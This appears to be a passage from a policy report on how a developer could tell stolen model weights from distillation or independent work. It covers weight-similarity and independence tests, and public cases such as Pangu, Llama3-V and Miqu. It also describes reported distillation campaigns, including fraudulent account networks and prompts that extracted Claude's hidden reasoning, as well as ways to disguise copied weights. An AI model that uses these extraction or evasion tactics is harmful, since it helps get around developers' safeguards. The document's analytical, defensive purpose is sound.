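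Zhang and colleagues' theoretical results suggest that a small model can't imitate a much larger one on everything, but may imitate it well enough on a short list of questions. A more varied set of questions should therefore make imitation harder, but would require more queries.

For A, weakened signs of copying are a greater danger than imitated ones. B's company wants its copy to look unrelated to A's model, and ordinary fine-tuning already makes many copies hard to recognise. To frame the company, a third country would have to get an imitation into the company's own product, which is much harder than copying a few bytes into malware, as the forger behind Olympic Destroyer did. But B could still argue that it was framed, especially if A's evidence is a short test that anyone could have studied in advance.

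### Copies that nobody can query

All these methods need answers from the suspect model, and a thief may never offer the model to the public. If B's army runs the stolen weights on an isolated network, A cannot query the model to get answers to compare. The same is true if B's company uses the model only to help its own engineers.

A might still obtain some of the model's writing through a spy or a leak. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed two tests for this. One looks for overlaps between the text and the developer's training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens, about as much as a few novels. The other can work with a few hundred tokens, less than a page or two. The developer repeats the last part of its training run several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. If the original run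 cost $100 million, repeating the last 1% would cost roughly $1 million each time. A would also have to know that the model wrote the text and that nobody had edited it much.

A pledge worded like the 2015 promise would not cover a copy stolen purely for military use, but it would cover one that B's government stole for a company's internal use. Even if A tested every AI service in B and found no match, it could not rule out that kind of breach.

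## Comparing weights when the rival publishes its model

Many leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights. If the company in country B did the same, the developer in country A could download the weights and compare them directly with its own, without needing a customer account or alerting anyone in B. This comparison can be far more conclusive than any study of the model's replies.

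### Why separately trained weights don't match

Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, each of which calculates one number and passes it on. Reordering the units doesn't change the result, as long as their connections move with them, and even ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Two companies could train on the same text, end up with units that do much the same jobs, and still have weight files that look unrelated because the units are in different orders.

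Training doesn't bring two models into line, for reasons that Zhang and Goldstein (2025) give in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors. Reordering the units, or rotating the coordinates in which they pass numbers to one another, leaves the errors unchanged. If α measures movement in one of these directions, then

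∂(error)/∂α = 0,

so nothing pushes α either way, and the model keeps the arrangement it got from its random starting weights. The argument is exact only for idealised training, and Adam, the usual training algorithm, doesn't fully meet its conditions. But Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong matches after developers had trained models on trillions of extra tokens.

A fine-tuned model starts from trained weights, so it inherits their arrangement. Fine-tuning also tends to change the weights only slightly, because the model already works and needs only small corrections.

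The developer can measure the resemblance by writing each model's weights as one long list and calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two random lists of *n* numbers, it is typically about 1/√*n*, or 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. If fine-tuning adds a random change with 5% of the original list's magnitude, the similarity is still 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999.

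*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern. Models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA stayed close to it, while independently trained models had almost no similarity to it. When Zeng and colleagues tried to push a model's weights away from their original direction during fine-tuning, its performance quickly deteriorated.

### Undoing a disguise

A thief can disguise the weights without damaging the model by shuffling its units. Suppose a layer turns its input *X* into

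*Y* = σ(*XW*₁)*W*₂,

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights and σ is a function applied to each unit separately. If *P* is a shuffle and *P*ᵀ undoes it, then

σ(*XW*₁*P*)*P*ᵀ*W*₂ = σ(*XW*₁)*PP*ᵀ*W*₂ = *Y*.

The thief can publish *W*₁*P* and *P*ᵀ*W*₂, which look nothing like the originals but give exactly the same answers.

HuRef avoids this problem by comparing products of weight tables instead of the tables themselves. In a simple attention layer, the part of a model that relates words to one another, two tables *Q* and *K* affect the output only through the product *QK*ᵀ. A thief can replace *Q* with *QC* and *K*ᵀ with *C*⁻¹*K*ᵀ, for any invertible table *C*, without changing this product. Zeng and colleagues built three such products in which the changes a thief is likely to make to hide the copying cancel out.

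Another approach is to compare the two models' activations, the numbers that the units of one layer produce, on the same text. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with 200 questions. If *X* holds one model's activations, with a row for each question, then *XX*ᵀ is a 200 by 200 table showing how similar the model's activations are for each pair of questions. *REEF* makes the same table for the other model and measures how well the two agree. Shuffling the units doesn't change the table, because (*XP*)(*XP*)ᵀ = *XX*ᵀ for any permutation matrix *P*. The two models can also have different numbers of units.

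Zhang and colleagues tried all three comparisons on models derived from Llama 2 7B.

| What happened to the model | Direct similarity | HuRef's measure | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens | 0.01 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
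| Pruning to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Shuffling the units | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

The direct score drops suspiciously early. HuRef's measure was 1.00 for the model fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens, so that model's weights had probably hardly changed. A few extra vocabulary entries in the file could have misaligned the two lists of weights. HuRef's poor score after shuffling seems to be an exception, since it scored at least 0.98 on shuffled versions of two other models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also found HuRef's measure stable under several kinds of reordering.

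REEF looks clearly better than the other methods here, but a high score may reflect distillation rather than copied weights. One of the suspect models had learned from the output probabilities of two other models without taking their weights. REEF still scored it 0.67 and 0.62 against those models, well above the 0.24 average for unrelated ones.

The accuracy of these methods also depends on the task. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), both HuRef and REEF picked the right parent for all 48 derived models, but they chose from only six families. REEF's lower score on LeafBench, 63.4%, came from deciding whether any two models were related. Zhang and Goldstein report 94.3% for HuRef at the same 1% false-positive rate.

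### Testing for independent training

A developer using a similarity score has to decide what score is too high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* by calculating a p-value under the assumption that the two models started from independent random weights.

The developer shuffles the units of its own model 99 times, then measures how closely the original and each shuffled version resemble the suspect. If the suspect is independent, the original is no more likely than any shuffled version to score highest, so its chance of doing so is 1%. This holds if the developer's own training method treats all units alike, as standard methods do. The test assumes nothing about how B's company trained its model, so A doesn't have to trust the company's account of its training.

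A faster version can give much smaller p-values. In each layer, the developer pairs each unit in its model with the most similar unit in the suspect model and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. It then combines the results from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens. For Llemma and Llama 2, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. They also trained two models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the tests didn't flag them as related. Those two models were trained on only 18 billion tokens, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how long training lasts.

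B's company could still defeat this test by shuffling the units before publication. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that uses two tables of weights found in each layer of most current models. To keep the model working, a thief probably has to shuffle both tables in the same way. The developer matches the units twice, once using each table, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Nobody has proved that this gives an exact p-value, but the result behaved like one on 141 pairs of independent models. The test still detected the relationship when Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of a model's 32 feed-forward layers with a wider one trained from scratch.

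This second test can also detect when only parts of a model came from another model. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Zhang and Goldstein calculate a p-value from the lists of numbers with which each model represents its vocabulary. They find the rotation that best fits one model's lists onto the other's, and then the shuffle closest to that rotation. If *s* measures how well the shuffle fits and *d* is the length of each list, they estimate the p-value as

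*d*! × e^(−*s*²/2).

The factor *d*! corrects for searching through every possible shuffle, much as A has to correct for testing many suspects. For *d* = 4,096, a perfect fit would score 4,096, but a score of 245 already gives a p-value far below one in 100 million. The method made no mistakes on LeafBench, though some combinations of disguises might still evade it.

Even a tiny p-value shows only that the models have a common origin, not which came first or whether both came from a third model. If A's developer had built its secret model on an open-weight one, B's company could have started from the same public file without breaking its commitment. The same would be true if A's developer had once published an early version of its own model. Distillation doesn't cause a false alarm in Zhu and colleagues' tests, because a distilled model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent.

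### Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), claims that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying parts of a model several times, letting different copies handle different inputs, and training the result further.

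The accusers used a simple statistic. For each of four tables of attention weights in every layer, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the weights are, and compared across models how it rises and falls from the first layer to the last. Pangu and Qwen had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four tables, or 0.927 on average. Most other pairs of models were between 0.3 and 0.7. The accusers also showed that the pattern survived in models with a known parent, including one that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

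Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied making it by further training another company's model. A Pangu developer reportedly replied on GitHub that unrelated models could also score highly on the same test.

The test reduces the roughly 14 billion weights of Qwen2.5-14B to 192 numbers, four for each of its 48 layers, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Design choices that two companies share might produce similar curves without any copying. The main comparison covered only twelve models, which make 66 pairs. Even if the other 65 pairs were all unrelated and independent, and all scored lower, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 4.5%. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

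The statistic later did better than this criticism suggests. Although Zhang and Goldstein were promoting a rival method, they found that the statistic detected 99.2% of related models on LeafBench at a 1% false-positive rate. But all the models on LeafBench descend from a handful of originals, so we can't use this result to estimate how often independent models from two companies would reach 0.927.

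The nearly overlapping curves convinced many people, and an anonymous post by someone claiming to work on Pangu added to the suspicion. But Huawei didn't admit to copying, and the two sides never agreed on a test. The accusation is plausible but unproven on this evidence. Both models were public, so comparing them unit by unit would have been more informative than comparing the 192 numbers. Even if Huawei had copied Qwen, it wouldn't have stolen secret weights, because Alibaba had released that version under a licence that lets others build on it.

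### Llama3-V and Miqu

In May 2024 two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images and had supposedly cost less than $500 to train. Users soon noticed that its structure and code nearly matched those of a MiniCPM model from a Tsinghua University laboratory and the company ModelBest. One user reported that it behaved like MiniCPM with a little random noise added to the weights.

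The most persuasive evidence came from Llama3-V's answers. Zhang and Goldstein recount that testers showed the model rare ancient Chinese characters and asked for their modern equivalents. MiniCPM's developers said they had collected and labelled such characters themselves and had not published the data, yet Llama3-V could read them too and even made some of the same mistakes. The two students withdrew the model and apologised, which ended the dispute, but the technical evidence had already made the copying hard to deny. MiniCPM's weights were also public, so the complaint was that the team had passed off other people's work as its own.

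The closest public case to a theft of secret weights is Miqu, a model that an anonymous user posted in January 2024. People noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only as a paid service. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

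Zhu and colleagues later confirmed that Miqu was derived from Llama 2. They compared three models with Llama 2 70B, and their test gave a p-value too small to represent for Miqu, but 0.571 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.539 for a third model, as expected if those two were unrelated to Llama 2. This didn't show that Miqu came from Mistral, because anyone could have retrained Llama 2. To show that, they would have needed Mistral's own copy, but Mensch's admission settled who owned the model.

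### Weights that stay private

In the Pangu and Llama3-V disputes, anyone could download both models and repeat the comparison. After the theft in country A, only the developer would have the original weights, and it couldn't publish them to prove its case. It could let a trusted laboratory run the tests, but country B might not accept the results.

The bigger problem is that a thief who knows about these tests has good reason to publish only models it trained itself, and to keep the stolen model behind a paid service or use it only internally.

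Suppose thieves publish a model derived from the stolen weights in one in ten cases, and A's test recognises 99% of those models. Checking every model published in B would then catch about 10% of thefts. If A thought there was a 50% chance that B had stolen the model, finding no match would lower that only to about 47%.

Some copies will be published anyway. A ministry might give stolen weights to a company without saying where they came from, and the company might release a smaller model made from them. An employee might leak the file, as happened with Miqu. Once a file is public, its publisher can't reliably recall it, and A can test it again whenever somebody invents a better method.

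Zeng and colleagues suggest a way to compare unpublished models. A company would turn HuRef's products into a picture of a dog, with similar dogs for related models, and publish it with a cryptographic proof that it had made the picture honestly. In their trial, 72 people matched models to their parents by looking at the dogs and were right 94.7% of the time. But the software sometimes drew similar dogs for unrelated models, so A couldn't safely accuse B based on a picture. B would also have to take part, and a thief could refuse.

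## Telling distillation apart from stolen weights and independent work

If the company in country B keeps its weights private, the developer in country A can only compare the two models' answers. Theft would explain a resemblance, but the company might instead have distilled the developer's model, trained on much the same public text, or started from the same open-weight model. It might even be forwarding its customers' questions to the developer's model and selling them the replies.

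Distillation, weight theft and independent work can all produce models that give similar answers, but they leave different evidence outside those answers. Distilling a model requires sending it an enormous number of queries, which usually pass through the developer's own systems, while someone who has stolen the weights doesn't need to send any.

### What the developer's records show

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese companies distill it using proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

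A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning is normal, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. To find coordinated accounts, a developer can look for shared payment methods, matching network addresses and traffic that rises and falls at the same times.

It then has to work out who is behind them. Anthropic said it traced one group of accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek through request metadata, the technical details sent with each query. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of a third campaign with MiniMax's published product plans, and noticed that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

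In February 2026, Anthropic accused these three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and Claude's reply. In June, it wrote to two US senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign with almost 25,000 accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In September, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February.

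| Reported in 2026 | Company | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
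| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Not every exchange is a new piece of training material. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already extracted. All the figures come from a competitor of these companies that has asked Congress to penalise them.

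The number of queries from one account may reveal little. The accounts in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which a busy office worker could match. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, an average of about one every 100 seconds per account. An alarm that checked each account's volume separately might have caught Alibaba's accounts on that day but missed all of Moonshot's.

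A developer's records also may not show distillation at all. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, one of the seven companies, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from sellers who had collected them through applications and routing services those people used. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that resold access to Claude and OpenAI's models so that it could save the customers' exchanges. Even if A's developer finds no suspicious accounts connected to B's company, B's company may have bought A's answers from somebody else.

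### The reasoning that wasn't for sale

Many leading models work through a problem in text before they answer. Developers often hide or summarise that text, partly because it would be very useful for training a competing model. Much of the activity described in Anthropic's September report was an attempt to obtain that reasoning.

Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek extracted Claude's hidden reasoning, using a coded reference in its replies that let the service retrieve that reasoning later. They saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

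Distillation that extracts a model's hidden reasoning looks more like the theft of a secret, because the developer took steps to keep that reasoning from its customers. A government relying on the 2015 promise would still have to argue that using deceptive prompts to extract the reasoning was "cyber-enabled theft".

The same tricks are evidence that these companies did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A company with the weights could run the model on its own computers and read the full reasoning. It would have little reason to maintain thousands of fake accounts, unless it wanted the campaign as a cover story for a theft.

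Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so if a rival's product closely resembled a model that no outsider could ever query, theft would be a much more plausible explanation. The developer would first have to check whether it had used the private model to train a public one, because the rival could then have produced the resemblance by distilling the public model.

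### The American agencies' advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies said the six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report names all of these companies except StepFun, and also names Xiaomi and SenseTime.

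Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the signs that the agencies told developers to look for:

- use around the clock, without the pauses a person would take
- an unusual balance between subscription use and use through the programming interface that software connects to
- new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage
- coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts
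- sudden changes in the information that identifies a user

Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. Automated customer service runs all night, a programmer with a big project may use up a new subscription on the first day, and a university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card. Companies that test models send repetitive prompts in bulk. Several signs together are much more suspicious, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that behavioural rules can misclassify a large business customer as a distiller, or the reverse.

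The companies also spread out their requests so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. They use official interfaces, cloud providers and "third-party aggregators that automatically obfuscate user metadata", according to the agencies, quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). A provider that sees only a third of a campaign may think it has an ordinary heavy user. The agencies therefore urged companies to share network addresses, query volumes and timing.

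The advisory's most important claim for a no-theft pledge is that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". On the standard intelligence scale, "likely" would mean a 55–80% chance that the government knew. The agencies did not claim that the government ordered, directed or paid for anything. SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction and only inferred the government's awareness.

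People can easily read more into the phrase. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises the agencies' position by saying that Beijing "tacitly encouraged" the practice without directing it. The difference matters because encouragement might count as knowing support under a pledge like the 2015 one, while awareness alone probably wouldn't.

### A match with the original itself

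Anthropic's September report accused Moonshot of silently forwarding some customers' questions to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with selected customers who used its models through certain coding tools, including Claude Code. This kind of forwarding would affect almost any test of a rival's answers.

If A's developer had tested such a service with the methods for recognising copied models, the replies would have matched its own model almost perfectly, because that model wrote them. The developer might have concluded that B's company had stolen the weights, when the company had paid for the answers or used a stolen account. The result could also vary with the tester's software or the day of the test, since the service might forward only some requests.

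To check for this, the developer could put a different random phrase in every test question and search its own records for those phrases. If one turns up, somebody has forwarded the question. A clean search is less conclusive, because the service could reword the question or send it through a provider whose records the developer can't see. If B's company has published B's weights, the developer can avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers.

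### Signs in the rival's model

A model's claim to be Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence of where the model came from. It may have learned the name from distilled answers, or from web pages, since people post so many chatbot conversations online. The service may also have forwarded the question to the real Claude or ChatGPT. A stolen copy may use the original's name too, but a thief would probably change that first. Instructions can also lead the original model to identify itself as another company's. The American agencies said that MiniMax had tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

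Watermarked text can provide better evidence. In one common design, the software that runs the model uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary in two before choosing each token, then makes tokens from one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up a weaker form of the same bias.

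If a model has learned nothing from the watermarked text, about half of its tokens should be favoured ones. When the share is *s* in a sample of *n* tokens, the developer can calculate

*z* = 2(*s* − 0.5)√*n*,

which measures how far the result is from chance. Suppose 51% of the rival's tokens are favoured. With 10,000 tokens, *z* is 2, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 2% of the time. With 100,000 tokens, *z* is 6.3, and the probability is less than one in a billion. This assumes that the tokens are independent, so the developer should count a repeated phrase only once.

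Unlike most of the other signs, a watermark can be evidence against theft. If the developer's software adds it while the model is running, it isn't in the weights, and a thief who ran them with his own software would produce unmarked text. A watermark in the output of B's model would then suggest that B's company had trained it on answers from the developer's model. However, a stolen copy could also show traces of the watermark if the developer had trained its own model on watermarked text. Or B's company might have picked up watermarked answers from the web. To rule out the web as the source, the developer could mark answers to suspicious accounts with a key it uses nowhere else.

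The American agencies suggested altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, for example by introducing stylistic inconsistencies, to make them less useful for training. A developer could record these changes and look for them in a suspect's next model. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

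If B's company has published B's weights, A's developer should rely on the tests for independent starting weights rather than on REEF. A distilled student passes those tests, but REEF can give it a suspiciously high score.

The subjects on which two models resemble each other might also help distinguish distillation from theft. Anthropic said that most of the campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. A student of Claude should therefore resemble it most in those areas, while a stolen copy should also share Claude's habits on subjects the campaigns didn't cover, such as the populations of obscure villages. A's developer could use its records to separate the subjects that suspicious accounts had covered from those they had not, then compare the two models on each. The developer would first have to test this method on models whose history it knew, because fine-tuning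 can remove a copy's habits and a student may pick up more than its training data directly covered.

### How much distillation explains

China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations groundless and without legal basis the day after the advisory. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. In Xinhua's account, the ministry didn't address the fake accounts or the hidden reasoning.

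Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports, but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

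A Moonshot employee did answer an earlier accusation, made by a White House adviser in July, that the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the employee, Randy Xian, replying sarcastically that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Several AI experts called the accusations political or reckless, objected that officials had given no justification, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

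Xian's dates are a good argument against Fable explaining most of K3's abilities, because a two-week gap limits how much it could have contributed. But they don't show that Moonshot took nothing from it. A company can train a model for months on other material and add a competitor's answers in the last few days, and if Anthropic is right about MiniMax, it can redirect its questions to a new model within a day. In September, the American agencies repeated their claim that Moonshot had used Fable to train K3.

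Release dates raise a similar question about DeepSeek. SecureWorld writes that the agencies connected DeepSeek's campaign with the training of V3 and R1, and listed GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 or Grok 4 came out. GPT-5 and Grok 4 could have helped with later versions of V3 or R1, but not with the original releases.

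The amount of text is harder to interpret, because a small share of the training data can matter a lot. A model usually learns general knowledge from trillions of ordinary tokens, and skills such as careful reasoning from a much smaller amount of good material at the end of training. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of a training set of 15 trillion. That small share makes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core, not merely a supplement" of these companies' work sound exaggerated, but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic says that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies collected produced significant improvements, though it doesn't say how large the improvements were.

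Measuring how much distillation improved a rival model would require training it twice, once with the distilled answers and once without, and comparing the two versions. Only B's company could do this properly, and it has no reason to publish the results. For now, the evidence that several Chinese companies collected Claude's answers on a huge scale seems considerably stronger than the evidence about how much those answers improved their models.

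### What would support a claim of stolen weights

American officials have described distillation as "stealing" and "a heist", but they are accusing these companies of taking a model's answers, and the evidence for that is weak evidence that anyone took its weights. The table shows how well each finding fits the main explanations, leaving aside services that forward questions to the original model.

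| Finding | Stolen weights | Distillation | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar answers or shared mistakes | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| The model gives the original's name | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Millions of questions from linked accounts | Not needed | Expected, unless the company bought transcripts | Unlikely |
| A watermark that the developer's software adds | Unlikely | Possible | Possible, through web text |
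| Planted facts that no customer ever saw | Possible | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Traces of the original's secret training order | Expected | Faint at most | Not expected |
| Units in the same arrangement, layer by layer | Expected, unless disguised | Not expected | Not expected |

A developer should keep its query records because they help it interpret planted facts. Suppose it trains its model on stories about an invented family, and B's model later gives the grandmother's name. If the records confirm that no customer ever received a response mentioning the family, distillation is a very poor explanation. The same answer would do almost nothing to rule out distillation if the records showed questions about the family from one of B's suspicious accounts.

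The last two rows are the strongest evidence. But if A's developer built its model on an open-weight one, the match would have to be in something the developer added, such as changes from its own later training.

None of this evidence shows how the weights got to B. A match of units could follow a break-in by B's intelligence service, a bribe to an employee, or a leak by a customer like the one that released Mistral's model. B's company could also have bought the file from a criminal.

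## Weighing evidence from security firms and AI developers

Much of the evidence described so far would belong to companies. In the hypothetical theft, the developer in country A holds the login records and the original weights, and the security firm it hires may recognise tools from break-ins at other customers. A's government sees none of this unless the companies share it. An AI developer also sees what people ask its models to do, which a spy agency can't easily observe.

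Security firms and AI developers choose what to publish, and they have products to sell. Before country A's government relies on their reports to accuse country B, it needs a way to tell a strong report from a weak one.

### Why the APT1 report persuaded people

The best-known report of this kind is Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), which argued that the group APT1 was the Chinese army's Unit 61398. Three years earlier, the firm had written that the Chinese government might authorise such hacking but that there was "no way to determine the extent of its involvement". In 2013 it said it had the evidence, and that none of it came from classified intelligence.

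Mandiant found that the group had broken into 141 organisations. From one of them, the hackers took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data in ten months, enough for six copies of a one-terabyte model. The keyboard evidence came from 1,905 logins to the hackers' own servers, 97% of which used the Chinese setting. Of the 832 IP addresses they connected from, 817 were in China. Mandiant also described three of the hackers by their online names. One, UglyGorilla, had registered domain names for the group and had publicly shown interest in China's "cyber troops" in 2004.

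The most useful part for outsiders was a set of more than 3,000 indicators of compromise, traces such as domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Anyone who ran a network could search their own records for them, even if they didn't trust Mandiant. A match would show that the group and its tools were real, though it wouldn't prove that the Chinese army was responsible. The Security Ledger's *Report Exposes Links Between Chinese Govt Hacking Group* said at the time that most people in the field already suspected the main conclusion, but recommended the report for the depth of its research.

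Mandiant expected the group to respond to publication by changing its techniques and becoming harder to follow. But publishing also brought Mandiant a great deal of publicity, and less than a year later FireEye bought the company for about $1 billion.

Some of the conclusions in Mandiant's report were better supported than others. The army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and Mandiant inferred from this chain of command that senior Party members must be directing any large hacking campaign within the army. The firm also concluded that the group concentrated on English-speaking countries, because 87% of the known victims had their headquarters in one. An American security firm would probably find most victims in those countries anyway, although the unit's requirement that its staff know English does support the conclusion.

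### Evidence that a state has kept its promise

*Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (Porter, 2017) argues that security firms, which mostly write about break-ins, can also show when a state is complying with an agreement. Porter was chief intelligence strategist at FireEye, which had reported a steep fall in Chinese commercial hacking around the time of the 2015 deal.

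Porter thought that FireEye's experience was representative because its customers included more than half of the Fortune 500. He accepted that Chinese hackers might have become stealthier, or switched to foreign subsidiaries and companies without outside security. But he thought it almost certain that some victim or security firm would have noticed if theft had continued at its old level. Genetics was a good test because China's five-year plan for 2016–2020 gave it priority, so hackers still had a reason to steal genetic research. FireEye nevertheless saw a dramatic drop in attacks on Western companies that did such research.

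Figures like these can protect an agreement. Some ambiguous break-ins will happen after any pledge, and if nobody has shown that the total is falling, politicians can present one of them as proof that the agreement has failed.

The argument is weaker for model theft. The group in Mandiant's report had at least 141 victims, so a firm could miss many of them and still see a trend. Only a few companies have frontier models. If a security firm protects three of eight leading developers and would notice half of the thefts from its customers, it has about a 19% chance of noticing a theft from a developer chosen at random from the eight.

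Porter also thought that firms should inform governments but leave enforcement to them. A firm can report who broke in, but deciding whether to hold a state to account also involves law and politics. A government may overlook industrial espionage by a friendly state but indict a rival's hackers for the same thing. Firms also don't always know what the hackers took, and may have to infer their purpose from the choice of target. This is a serious gap because the 2015 wording makes commercial intent part of the breach.

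### Which break-ins firms report

In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay examine 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 by security firms and 71 by independent research centres. They argue that firms publish mainly to attract customers, and therefore favour unusual techniques, rich victims and notorious hackers. To test this, they counted how many of the firms' reports covered attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, who can rarely afford expensive security. Only 82 of the 629 did, and only 22 made such attacks their main subject.

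These numbers alone don't prove bias, since hackers might rarely attack activists. Reports on APT28, a Russian group, are better evidence. One security firm counted the targets of an APT28 phishing campaign in 2016 and found that 36% belonged to civil society, yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on the group mentioned civil society.

Commercial reports also focused on a few countries. They attributed 40 campaigns against civil society to a state, and blamed China, Russia or Iran for 35 of them. The independent centres blamed those three countries for six campaigns and other governments for at least 11. Maschmeyer and colleagues admit that the independent centres are biased too, because they look specifically for attacks on civil society. One of those colleagues, Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, which produced some of the independent reports.

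The commercial bias could help A if Chinese spies stole a model from a leading American developer. With a rich victim and a notorious suspect, an American security firm would have strong commercial reasons to publish its findings, if its customer agreed. The same firm might have less interest in a theft from a small laboratory in a poor country, or in one by an American ally. A government that relied on published reports could therefore badly underestimate how much its allies steal.

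The number of reported thefts also depends on how many customers a firm monitors. Suppose a firm finds 10 thefts among 1,000 customers one year and 16 among 2,000 the next. The total has risen by 60%, but the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. Outsiders can't tell that the rate fell unless the firm publishes how many customers it monitored each year.

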